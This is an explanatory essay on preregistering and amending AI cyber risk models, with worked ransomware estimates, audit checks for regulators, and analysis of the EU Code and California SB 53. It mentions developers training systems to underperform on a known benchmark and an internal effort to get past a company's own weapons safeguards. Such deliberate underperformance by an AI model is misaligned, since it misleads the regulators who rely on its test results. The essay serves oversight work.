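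The simplest precaution is to choose a successor to the benchmark and question the experts about both before freezing the model. That roughly doubles the experts' work, and the successor may not stay useful for long either. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI system had completed the institute's cyber range "The Last Ones" for the first time. An AI system completed its much harder successor within eight months, even though that range had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

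An index that combines many benchmarks would last longer than a single benchmark. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. The method estimates both students' ability and questions' difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so two students can be compared even if they sat different exams. In the same way, new benchmarks can extend the scale upward as old ones saturate.

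The index has weaknesses as an input to a risk model. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the strongest systems precisely, so Anthropic found wide error bars around Mythos Preview on its own version of the index. The company also estimated that its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times faster than before, depending on the date at which it split the trend. An expert who can picture what a criminal could do with an AI system that solves a particular puzzle may have no idea what a criminal could do with a system that scores 160 on the index.

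Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Risk modellers could test an updating rule in the same way before freezing it, by applying it to the AI systems of the previous two years to see what estimates it would have given.

### Other assumptions that failed in 2026

A model that looks a year ahead must assume how quickly AI will improve. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, an eight-month doubling time multiplies task length by 2.8, and a 4.7-month doubling time multiplies it by 5.9. A modeller who froze the November figure would have had to abandon it within three months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber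 capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this jump was the start of a faster trend.

An early reading of new evidence can also be wrong. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to need six to 18 months to match the model's cyber skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that within a month, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step corporate attack in two of ten runs, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. That made the lead look tiny, but AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The version Anthropic gave its partners completed the attack in six of ten runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Epoch AI later estimated that Mythos Preview was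 about seven months ahead of the industry trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A modeller who removed the assumed lead in early May might have wanted to restore part of it by June.

SaferAI held defences constant because it thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. In April 2026, some defenders briefly had access first, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. Some of the increase probably came from much higher spending on the search, and earlier AI models might have found many of the same flaws. The effect on break-ins is also uncertain, since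 a published flaw helps attackers until companies install the fix. The constant-defence assumption had clearly failed, but it was hard to say whether correcting it would raise or lower the estimate.

SaferAI also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI system. Criminals had no authorised access to Mythos Preview, so a modeller would need to estimate when they could get something as good without safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, provide a rough estimate. AISI found that recent ones perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Assuming an eight-month delay for criminals would have been reasonable in 2025 but too optimistic a year later.

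Attackers also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that was known for stealing and encrypting files but now increasingly just steals them. If every group did this, the ransomware model's encryption step would no longer apply. Removing it raises the success rate from 2 to 2.5 percent and the estimate to $25 million, before accounting for any change in how much victims pay.

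SaferAI partly expected all this. Murray and colleagues write that cyber risk models will need constant updating and will have to be replaced by new ones. A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The security firm fromIT reports in *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* that the NCSC considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, a group that includes SaferAI's models, published in December 2025.

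### Reporting an update and an amendment separately

The frozen ransomware model has 2,000 attempts a year and $500,000 of damage per success. The new AI system's benchmark score raises the chance of getting in from 0.10 to 0.12. The mapping prescribes this change, so the modeller only has to redo the multiplication:

2,000 × (0.12 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) × $500,000 = $24 million

The estimate is still below the threshold. Then reports arrive of people with no hacking background using the system to attack companies. The specification has no place for them, so the modeller writes an amendment adding 200 novices who make 20 attempts each and succeed 1 percent of the time:

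200 × 20 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $20 million

| Version | Successful attacks per year | Expected damage | Against the $25 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen estimate | 40 | $20 million | Below |
| With the mapped update | 48 | $24 million | Below |
| With the update and the amendment | 88 | $44 million | Above |

The modeller should publish both the $24 million figure, which reflects only the mapping, and the $44 million figure, which also includes the amendment. The mapping added $4 million to the original $20 million, and the amendment added another $20 million. Publishing both lets a regulator see that the verdict depends on the amendment, which nobody planned. If the modeller published only the $44 million, readers might attribute the whole increase to the mapping, which was fixed in advance.

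There is more reason to doubt the numbers for novices than the mapped one. Murray and colleagues point out that when a type of attack doesn't yet happen, the baseline is zero, so experts have to choose absolute values instead of judging how far a known figure will rise. Someone could defend 50 novices or 1,000. The modeller can reduce this problem by fixing the wording of the new questions before putting them to the original panel, and by not showing the panel the total.

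The verdict here doesn't depend much on the exact values. The estimate after the mapped update is only $1 million below the threshold, so three successful novice attacks a year would push it over. The regulator could therefore conclude that the estimate exceeds the threshold even if the true figure is far below 40.

The amendment might also change the threshold. If the regulator set it at $25 million because the original scenario represented a tenth of a $250 million limit for all ransomware, adding novices increases that share. At 15 percent, the threshold would be $37.5 million and the estimate would still exceed it. At 20 percent, it would be $50 million and the estimate would fall within it. An amendment that widens a scenario therefore has to state the new share and give reasons for it.

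The change in the estimate was easy to split between its causes here because the novices' damage is added on. When changes multiply, the split depends on which is applied first. Suppose the amendment had merged the two middle steps, which doubles the estimate. If the mapped update comes first, it adds $4 million and the merger adds $24 million. If the merger comes first, it adds $20 million and the update adds $8 million. In both cases the estimate rises from $20 million to $48 million.

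Shapley values solve this by averaging each change's contribution over every possible order of the changes, which here gives $6 million for the update and $22 million for the merger. Murray and colleagues use the same method to divide AI's effect among the parts of their formula, but on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, each factor's contribution is the logarithm of its own increase, so the order doesn't matter. The two methods agree closely in this example, with the update getting 21 percent of the rise, but a team should still choose one before the freeze.

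Each amendment also needs an entry in a public log. Anthropic published its system card on 7 April 2026 and listed four corrections the next day, including the removal of a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. A risk model's log should also record how each change affected the total and whether the person proposing it knew the effect beforehand.

### Deciding when to amend

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe didn't agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally agreed that substantive new evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed calendar alone isn't enough. A team that relies only on a calendar may wait too long when AI is moving fast and waste effort when little has changed. Possible triggers include a significantly more capable AI system, a new kind of attack campaign, a new capability test, and the failure of a core assumption.

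The events of 2026 support revising a risk model when a "significantly more capable" AI model appears, rather than once a year. An annual review of a risk model frozen in December 2025 would have come after Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the first successful attacks on AISI's hardest range. But fixed review dates have one advantage for preregistration, because nobody can choose them to suit the result. "Significantly more capable" is as vague as the wording in AI companies' safety frameworks, so a team could revise early if it dislikes its estimate or put off revision if it likes it.

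A sensible compromise is a review every three months plus triggers that an outsider can check. For the ransomware model, the triggers might be:

- an AI system scores above 90 percent on the benchmark in the mapping
- a national cyber agency reports a method of attack that the model has no step for
- the number of recorded attacks in a quarter is more than double or less than half what the model implies

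The last trigger works in both directions, which matters because most of the events that make the news suggest more risk.

Someone has to monitor a model's assumptions to notice when one fails. Workshop participants proposed a register that lists every assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence. Incident databases, threat intelligence and records of how people use AI systems would then show which entries need attention. A modeller outside an AI company may lack access to the usage records. Jackson and colleagues also report worries that both risk modelling and AI evaluation lack the resources to keep up.

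Medical researchers have long changed studies while they run. In an adaptive clinical trial, they plan in advance how early results may alter the rest of the trial, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. The plan has to account for the extra chances of a false alarm when researchers test the results repeatedly. If they test a useless drug at the usual 5 percent level at five points during a trial, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. Using a 1.6 percent level each time reduces that chance to roughly 5 percent.

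This arithmetic doesn't apply to a risk model, which has no false-alarm rate to correct, but the division of labour does. In a trial, an independent committee usually examines the early results while the people running the trial remain blind to them. A risk team could likewise ask an outside panel to decide whether the evidence meets a trigger, and whether an amendment is justified, before anyone calculates how the amendment would change the total.

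Trials also provide a precedent for unplanned additions. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments began in March 2020 and later added new treatments, such as the drug tocilizumab, without having to stop the comparisons already under way. Adding the novices as a separate term is similar because it leaves the frozen calculation intact for anyone who rejects the amendment.

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniël Lakens offers a way to judge individual changes to a plan. He lists five situations in which researchers may need to depart from one: an unforeseen event, an error in the plan, missing information, a false assumption, and a failed supporting hypothesis. In each case he asks how the change affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test. A test is severe if it would probably expose a false claim. A departure can improve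 validity, and sometimes severity too, so following the plan exactly may produce a worse study.

Replacing a saturated benchmark improves validity, since the old score no longer measures the difference between AI systems. But if the team tries four replacements and keeps the one that gives $24 million, the test loses much of its severity. The novice amendment corrects a false assumption about who attacks. How severe the test remains after that amendment depends on whether the team would have accepted equally strong evidence for removing a group of attackers. A team can show that it would by writing the standard of evidence into the specification and publishing the amendments it rejected.

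### Raising the estimate now and lowering it later

A regulator might want amendments that raise the risk estimate to take effect at once, while those that lower it wait for review. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and delay useful products, but a missed danger may cause damage that nobody can undo. An AI company also has more reason to propose reductions than increases, so reductions arguably need more scrutiny.

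The rule biases the estimate upward even if every amendment is honest. Suppose that each quarter someone proposes one amendment, equally likely to add or subtract $4 million, and that reviews of reductions take six months. On average, one reduction is under review at any time. The published estimate is therefore $4 million too high on average, which would raise a true $22 million to $26 million, above the threshold.

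That bias stays constant, but if the reviewers also reject half of the valid reductions, the error grows by an average of $1 million a quarter, with no limit. A slow or understaffed review panel would have a similar effect. After a few years people might stop taking the estimate seriously, which would defeat the purpose of the caution.

It is better to apply the asymmetry to the safeguards than to the estimate. The team would publish a best estimate that includes every amendment with adequate evidence, whether it raises or lowers the risk, alongside a cautious estimate that leaves out unreviewed reductions. The regulator could act on the cautious estimate for a limited time, say 60 days, after which a reduction would take effect unless reviewers had given a reason to reject it. Reviewers should also check increases within the same period and reverse any that prove unjustified. Otherwise critics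 could keep the estimate high by proposing one alarming amendment after another.

### Carlsmith's move from 5 to above 10 percent

Carlsmith published his six-premise estimate of about 5 percent in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10 percent in a note added to the report. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

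Many combinations of changes to the premises' probabilities would produce the increase. The third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and the fifth is that the damage grows until humanity loses power. Raising the third from 40 to 78 percent would be enough, as would raising each of the two from 40 to 56 percent. The first change would suggest pessimism about the technical problem, while the second would also imply less faith in people's ability to correct mistakes. He might equally have come to doubt the model's structure, or decided that multiplying six cautious numbers had made the original total too low.

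The note was honest and easy to find, which many researchers don't manage when they depart from a plan. But it omitted the six revised numbers and a sentence on each, which would have taken up half a page and let others learn from the amendment.

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith argued that someone who can predict that the next AI system will make them more worried should already be more worried now. For a consistent forecaster, the average of the estimates they might hold later equals their estimate today. So someone who says 5 percent should see at most an even chance of ever reaching 10 percent, since a higher chance would push today's average above 5.

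A single doubling is therefore not a sign of a mistake. A long series of increases is more suspicious, and a risk team can use it to check its updating rules. If nine of ten amendments have raised the estimate, the evidence has been unusually one-sided, the original model left out too much, or the procedure accepts increases more easily than decreases.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its dates drew on models that estimate when AI will match the best human programmers at a much lower cost. These models forecast a date rather than an amount of harm, but they are relevant here because outsiders examined their structure closely. The scenario's title caused confusion because 2027 was the team's single most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later.

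One of the models extended a trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, with substantial weight on a version in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take about 33 months, compared with 50 at a steady rate. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, so task length becomes infinite by then whatever the starting point. Starting from tasks a million times shorter would add 20 doublings to the original ten but only about 15 months.

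In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal published a long analysis of the models and their code. He objected that the team had barely justified the accelerating curve, that the curve fitted past data poorly, and that the code didn't always match the written description. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, accepted some of the criticisms but defended the broader forecast, which also relied on judgments from outside the models. The exchange was possible because the team had published its code. Monte Carlo simulation had not revealed the problem, because a wide range of starting values led to similar dates.

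At the end of December 2025 the project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier model. The new date is much more informative because the team explained it, attributing most of the difference to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

It still doesn't separate the effect of the new structure from the effect of the new parameter values. To do that, the team could run the new structure with the old values wherever both models use the same quantity, and publish the resulting date. The team also didn't register the replacement before seeing its results, so outsiders can't know how many versions it tried or whether it would have kept revising the model if the date had been more surprising. The new model may well be better than the old one, but the reasons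 to believe so are its arguments and its fit to the data, not the fact that it came later.

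## Judging whether a pre-specified estimate deserves trust

Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that criminals using its new system will cause $20 million of ransomware damage a year, which is below the $25 million threshold. It also says it fixed its risk model before seeing any results. The regulator wasn't there when the team built the model, but she has the specification, the final report and the log of amendments. She can run five checks on these documents. She starts with the dates, because the other checks can't show much if the team already knew the answer when it fixed the model. The failures described below are invented examples.

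| Check | What to ask for | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the freeze come before anyone could see results? | A deposit receipt from an outside body, and the date of the first expert answer | The team deposited the specification on 3 March, but the first expert answered on 10 February |
| 2. Would two teams build the same model from the document? | The specification and one set of parameter values | One programmer gets $20 million and another gets $34.4 million, because they read the sentence about phishing differently |
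| 3. How many versions did the team register? | The registry's list of deposits, and a signed statement from the team | The team registered three structures for the same question and published one |
| 4. Did the team report every planned output? | The specification and the report, side by side | The team promised a version with the two middle steps merged, which gives $40 million, and left it out |
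| 5. Do the amendments lean one way? | The full log, including rejected proposals | Eight of nine amendments lowered the estimate |

The first check compares the date of the freeze with the date when anyone on the team could first see an answer, which may be weeks before the final calculation. A trial run with simulated experts counts as seeing an answer, since it shows roughly where the total will fall. If the freeze came after the team could see an answer, the regulator should treat the estimate as exploratory. It may still be accurate, but the registration is no evidence that nobody steered it.

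The second check takes the most work because the two programmers must build the model without talking to each other. AI coding agents could do it with little human effort, but two copies of the same agent may resolve an ambiguity in the same way and so hide it. Any difference between the two totals is how far the company could have moved the result after the freeze while still following its own plan, which is $14.4 million in the table's example.

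Registering several versions gives a company more chances of a convenient answer. Five of the 12 ransomware structures described earlier give estimates below the threshold. A company that registers one of the 12 at random has a 42 percent chance of picking one of those five. If it registers three, the chance of including at least one of them rises to 84 percent. The regulator can detect this from a registry's list only if the company used one registry and one name, so it also needs the signed statement.

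Audits in psychology found that most researchers departed from their plans without fully disclosing the changes, so the regulator should compare the plan and the report line by line. If the report omits a planned output, she can calculate it herself if she has the code, and should otherwise assume it was unfavourable.

If each amendment were equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, at least eight of nine would lower it only about 2 percent of the time. The sizes also matter. Four amendments that each add $500,000 and one that removes $8 million look cautious by count, but together they cut the estimate by $6 million. Amendments made honestly can also go mostly in one direction, but after the AI news of 2026 a run of reductions would need much better evidence than a run of increases.

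### Choosing a favourable model and freezing it honestly

A company can pass all five checks with a model it chose because of the answer it gives. It doesn't need expert estimates, because its own staff can guess the parameters well enough to see which structures give low totals. The lowest total among the 12 ransomware structures, $12.6 million, comes from the one in which criminals pick one entry route at random and the attack fails if the victim has usable backups. The company can register that structure, question the experts, publish everything it promised and amend nothing. The dates would be correct even though the company had chosen the structure for its low total before registering it.

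Leaving out scenarios has the same effect. In the earlier example, attackers with no hacking background added $20 million to the estimate. A company that left them out of its specification could still follow it perfectly. The regulator can read the list of scenarios, but she has to notice what is missing from it. Jackson and colleagues report that there are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity. They consider models that cover only some scenarios less suited to setting thresholds or assuring safety, because those uses require an upper bound or a worst case.

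The company may also choose its own threshold. If it expects damage of about $20 million, it can announce a limit of $50 million a year ahead and meet it comfortably. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and judges the risk against them later. That order stops a company from loosening a limit once it has the results, but not from setting a loose limit at the start, so the regulator should ask who chose the number and what the alternatives were.

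### Letting someone else choose the structure

The most direct remedy is for a regulator or standards body to set the structure. Companies then can't pick a convenient one, and their estimates become comparable. But a mistake in the official structure affects every estimate, and the structure may be slow to change. Companies would also know which benchmark the formula uses, and could train their systems to do badly on it without making them any safer. Cybersecurity is the easiest place to start because modellers can build on MITRE's public catalogue of attack steps. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

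Rival teams are another option. Suppose the company's team registers the $12.6 million structure and a team of critics registers the highest of the 12, which gives $68.8 million. Three choices account for the whole difference:

- Merging the two middle steps doubles the estimate.
- Letting criminals try both entry routes in each attack multiplies it by 1.9.
- Dropping the backups step multiplies it by 1.4.

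The regulator now has three narrower questions to settle instead of one argument about the total. She might learn from incident reports, for example, whether intruders who gain administrator rights nearly always spread through the network. She shouldn't average the two totals, which would give $40.7 million, because each team could then shift the average in its favor by registering a more extreme structure. Using rival teams also costs about twice as much as using one.

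A hostile review is a less expensive check that replaces ordinary outside criticism before the freeze. The critic looks for missing routes and scenarios that would raise the estimate. The company answers each objection in writing and includes the ones it rejected in the specification. The review is worth little if the company picked a friendly critic or allowed only two days for the work. A regulator could keep the company from choosing its own critic by assigning one at random from a pool. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment and deliberately adversarial arrangements among the topics that need research.

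A critic who changes the specification has helped to write it, so someone else should run the five checks afterwards. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe took this view of auditing in general, holding that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it. They suggested borrowing from independent verification and validation, an engineering practice in which a separate organisation checks the work. Some wanted AI companies to be responsible for building the baseline risk models, leaving outside evaluators to test, challenge or extend them with their own information.

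Governments can still put pressure on an assessor that is independent of the companies. Participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draws on many separately built models and presents a common view. They also noted that its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. A body that combined AI risk models would face similar pressure from both companies and states.

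### What the EU Code requires

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling. Companies that sign it also commit to basing the modelling on written scenarios and to estimating the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number, a label such as "moderate", or a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact.

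The chapter does not require a company to fix the structure of its risk model before it has results. It describes five parts of the analysis, including testing the AI model, modelling the risk and estimating it, and allows them to overlap and repeat. A company can therefore test its AI model, look at the scores and then decide how to model the risk. This is sensible for discovering unexpected dangers, but it places almost no limit on the analyst's choices.

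The rules for acceptance criteria are tighter. Each company has to write a framework that defines measurable risk tiers and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets this as requiring companies to define the tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their risk tolerance just before a release.

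That reading slightly overstates the text. The deadlines depend on notification and release, and a company may have test results before either deadline passes. It can also update the framework later, as long as it logs what changed, why and when. The Code sometimes effectively forces a late change, because it requires at least one tier above any the model has reached. If tests show that a new model has passed the top tier, the company has to define a higher one when it already knows the scores.

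The Code gives regulators some of what they need for the checks. Companies must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and of every update, within five business days of approving it. The office can compare those dates with the dates of the tests. Companies must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold, and update their report if one of them occurs. That requirement is close to a trigger for revising a frozen risk model.

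The Code's provisions on outside evaluators are less useful here because they require independent experts to test the AI model, with some exceptions, but don't require anyone independent to examine the structure of the risk model. A company could feed excellent external test scores into a formula that no outsider has reviewed.

### What California requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's main duties, requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't require them to fix a threshold, a risk model or an estimation method before they see those results.

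A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore see its test results, raise a threshold on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and publish the new threshold and its justification only on 31 March, four weeks after the release. A rule that required publication before the release would prevent this with little added burden.

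The law could still help a company that wants to bind itself. Developers must comply with the frameworks they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company promised in its framework to deposit every risk model before questioning experts, skipping the deposit would break the law. It could drop the promise later, but only by publishing the change and a justification.

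Outsiders may struggle to run the second check on what companies publish, because the law lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Companies must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea behind SB 53, which is that companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Verification is still weak in California. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, lists two newer laws. One creates a voluntary scheme for government-approved auditors, and the other sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors, with independence standards, from 2029. Neither requires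 developers to be audited. In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent verification mandatory.

### How developers have changed their thresholds

OpenAI's 2023 draft threshold for hacking included a doubling of productivity, which two teams could at least try to measure. The second version of its framework instead sets the threshold at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Two careful teams could disagree about what counts as reasonably hardened, so the newer wording would do worse on the second check. Amazon's threshold describes the attacker more precisely, as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive hacking, but depends on whether the AI gives that person "material uplift". Jackson and colleagues found in *Toward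 Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that companies' thresholds are typically not grounded in specific threat models. In January 2026, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had no threshold for it.

Anthropic has changed thresholds more openly. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's safety policy since the previous risk report, including updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Listing these changes next to the findings is good practice because readers can see that the company no longer applies the old standard. To run the first check, a reviewer would also need to know whether the people who changed each threshold had already seen test results for the models in the report.

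Anthropic gave two different answers in two days on whether the threshold for AI research had been met, which concerns AI assistance that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November 2026, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it told investors in a share filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

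Anthropic took the more cautious view in the filing, although companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks to investors. There is no sign here that it interpreted the threshold in its own favour, but a reviewer with only one of the documents would have reached the opposite verdict from a reviewer with only the other. A specification should therefore state whether a forecast is enough to cross a threshold or whether an observed result is required.

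Anthropic also keeps a public archive of old safety goals, a useful pattern for a log of amendments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of a goal from February 2026, which was to build an internal method of getting past the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of outside testers. In October the company announced that it had succeeded, describing a comparison with outside tests of its biological weapons safeguards. The narrower scope of that comparison may have a simple explanation, but readers can ask about it only because the original wording is still available.

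### When the effort is worth it

Jackson and colleagues expect that a system built around pre-registered thresholds will need simpler, more repeatable models and clearer procedures than exploratory analysis does. A simpler model is easier to check because it has fewer possible versions. Three open yes-or-no choices produce eight versions, and ten produce 1,024. A simple model may miss things that a detailed one would include, but a reviewer has a realistic chance of finding out whether anyone steered its result.

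The full procedure makes most sense when an estimate will decide whether the party producing it has to do something expensive. The clearest case is an AI company estimating the risk of its own product against a regulator's threshold. A campaign group that submits an estimate to support a ban should face the same checks.

Even then, the effort can be wasted if the estimate is far from the threshold. The highest of the 12 ransomware structures gives about 3.4 times the main estimate. If the main estimate were $5 million, the highest would be about $17 million, so no structure on the list would put it above the $25 million threshold. A regulator could then skip the full procedure, as long as someone other than the company drew up the list of structures.

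Early exploration rarely justifies the cost, because a freeze would preserve the team's first mistakes or fill the log with amendments.

Ranking safeguards usually needs less protection too. Jackson and colleagues suggest that lower-bound or directional estimates may be good enough for setting priorities, whereas enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds. A company that wants to spend its own security budget well has little reason to fool itself about which safeguard works best. But if one safeguard would drive away customers and another would cost almost nothing, the company has a reason to steer the ranking towards the cheaper one.

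For cases in between, a company's team can write one page stating the question, the threshold, the formula and the statistic it will report, and email it to the regulator before the first expert answers. This takes about a day. It would leave many smaller choices open, but it would stop the company from switching from the mean to the median after seeing both.
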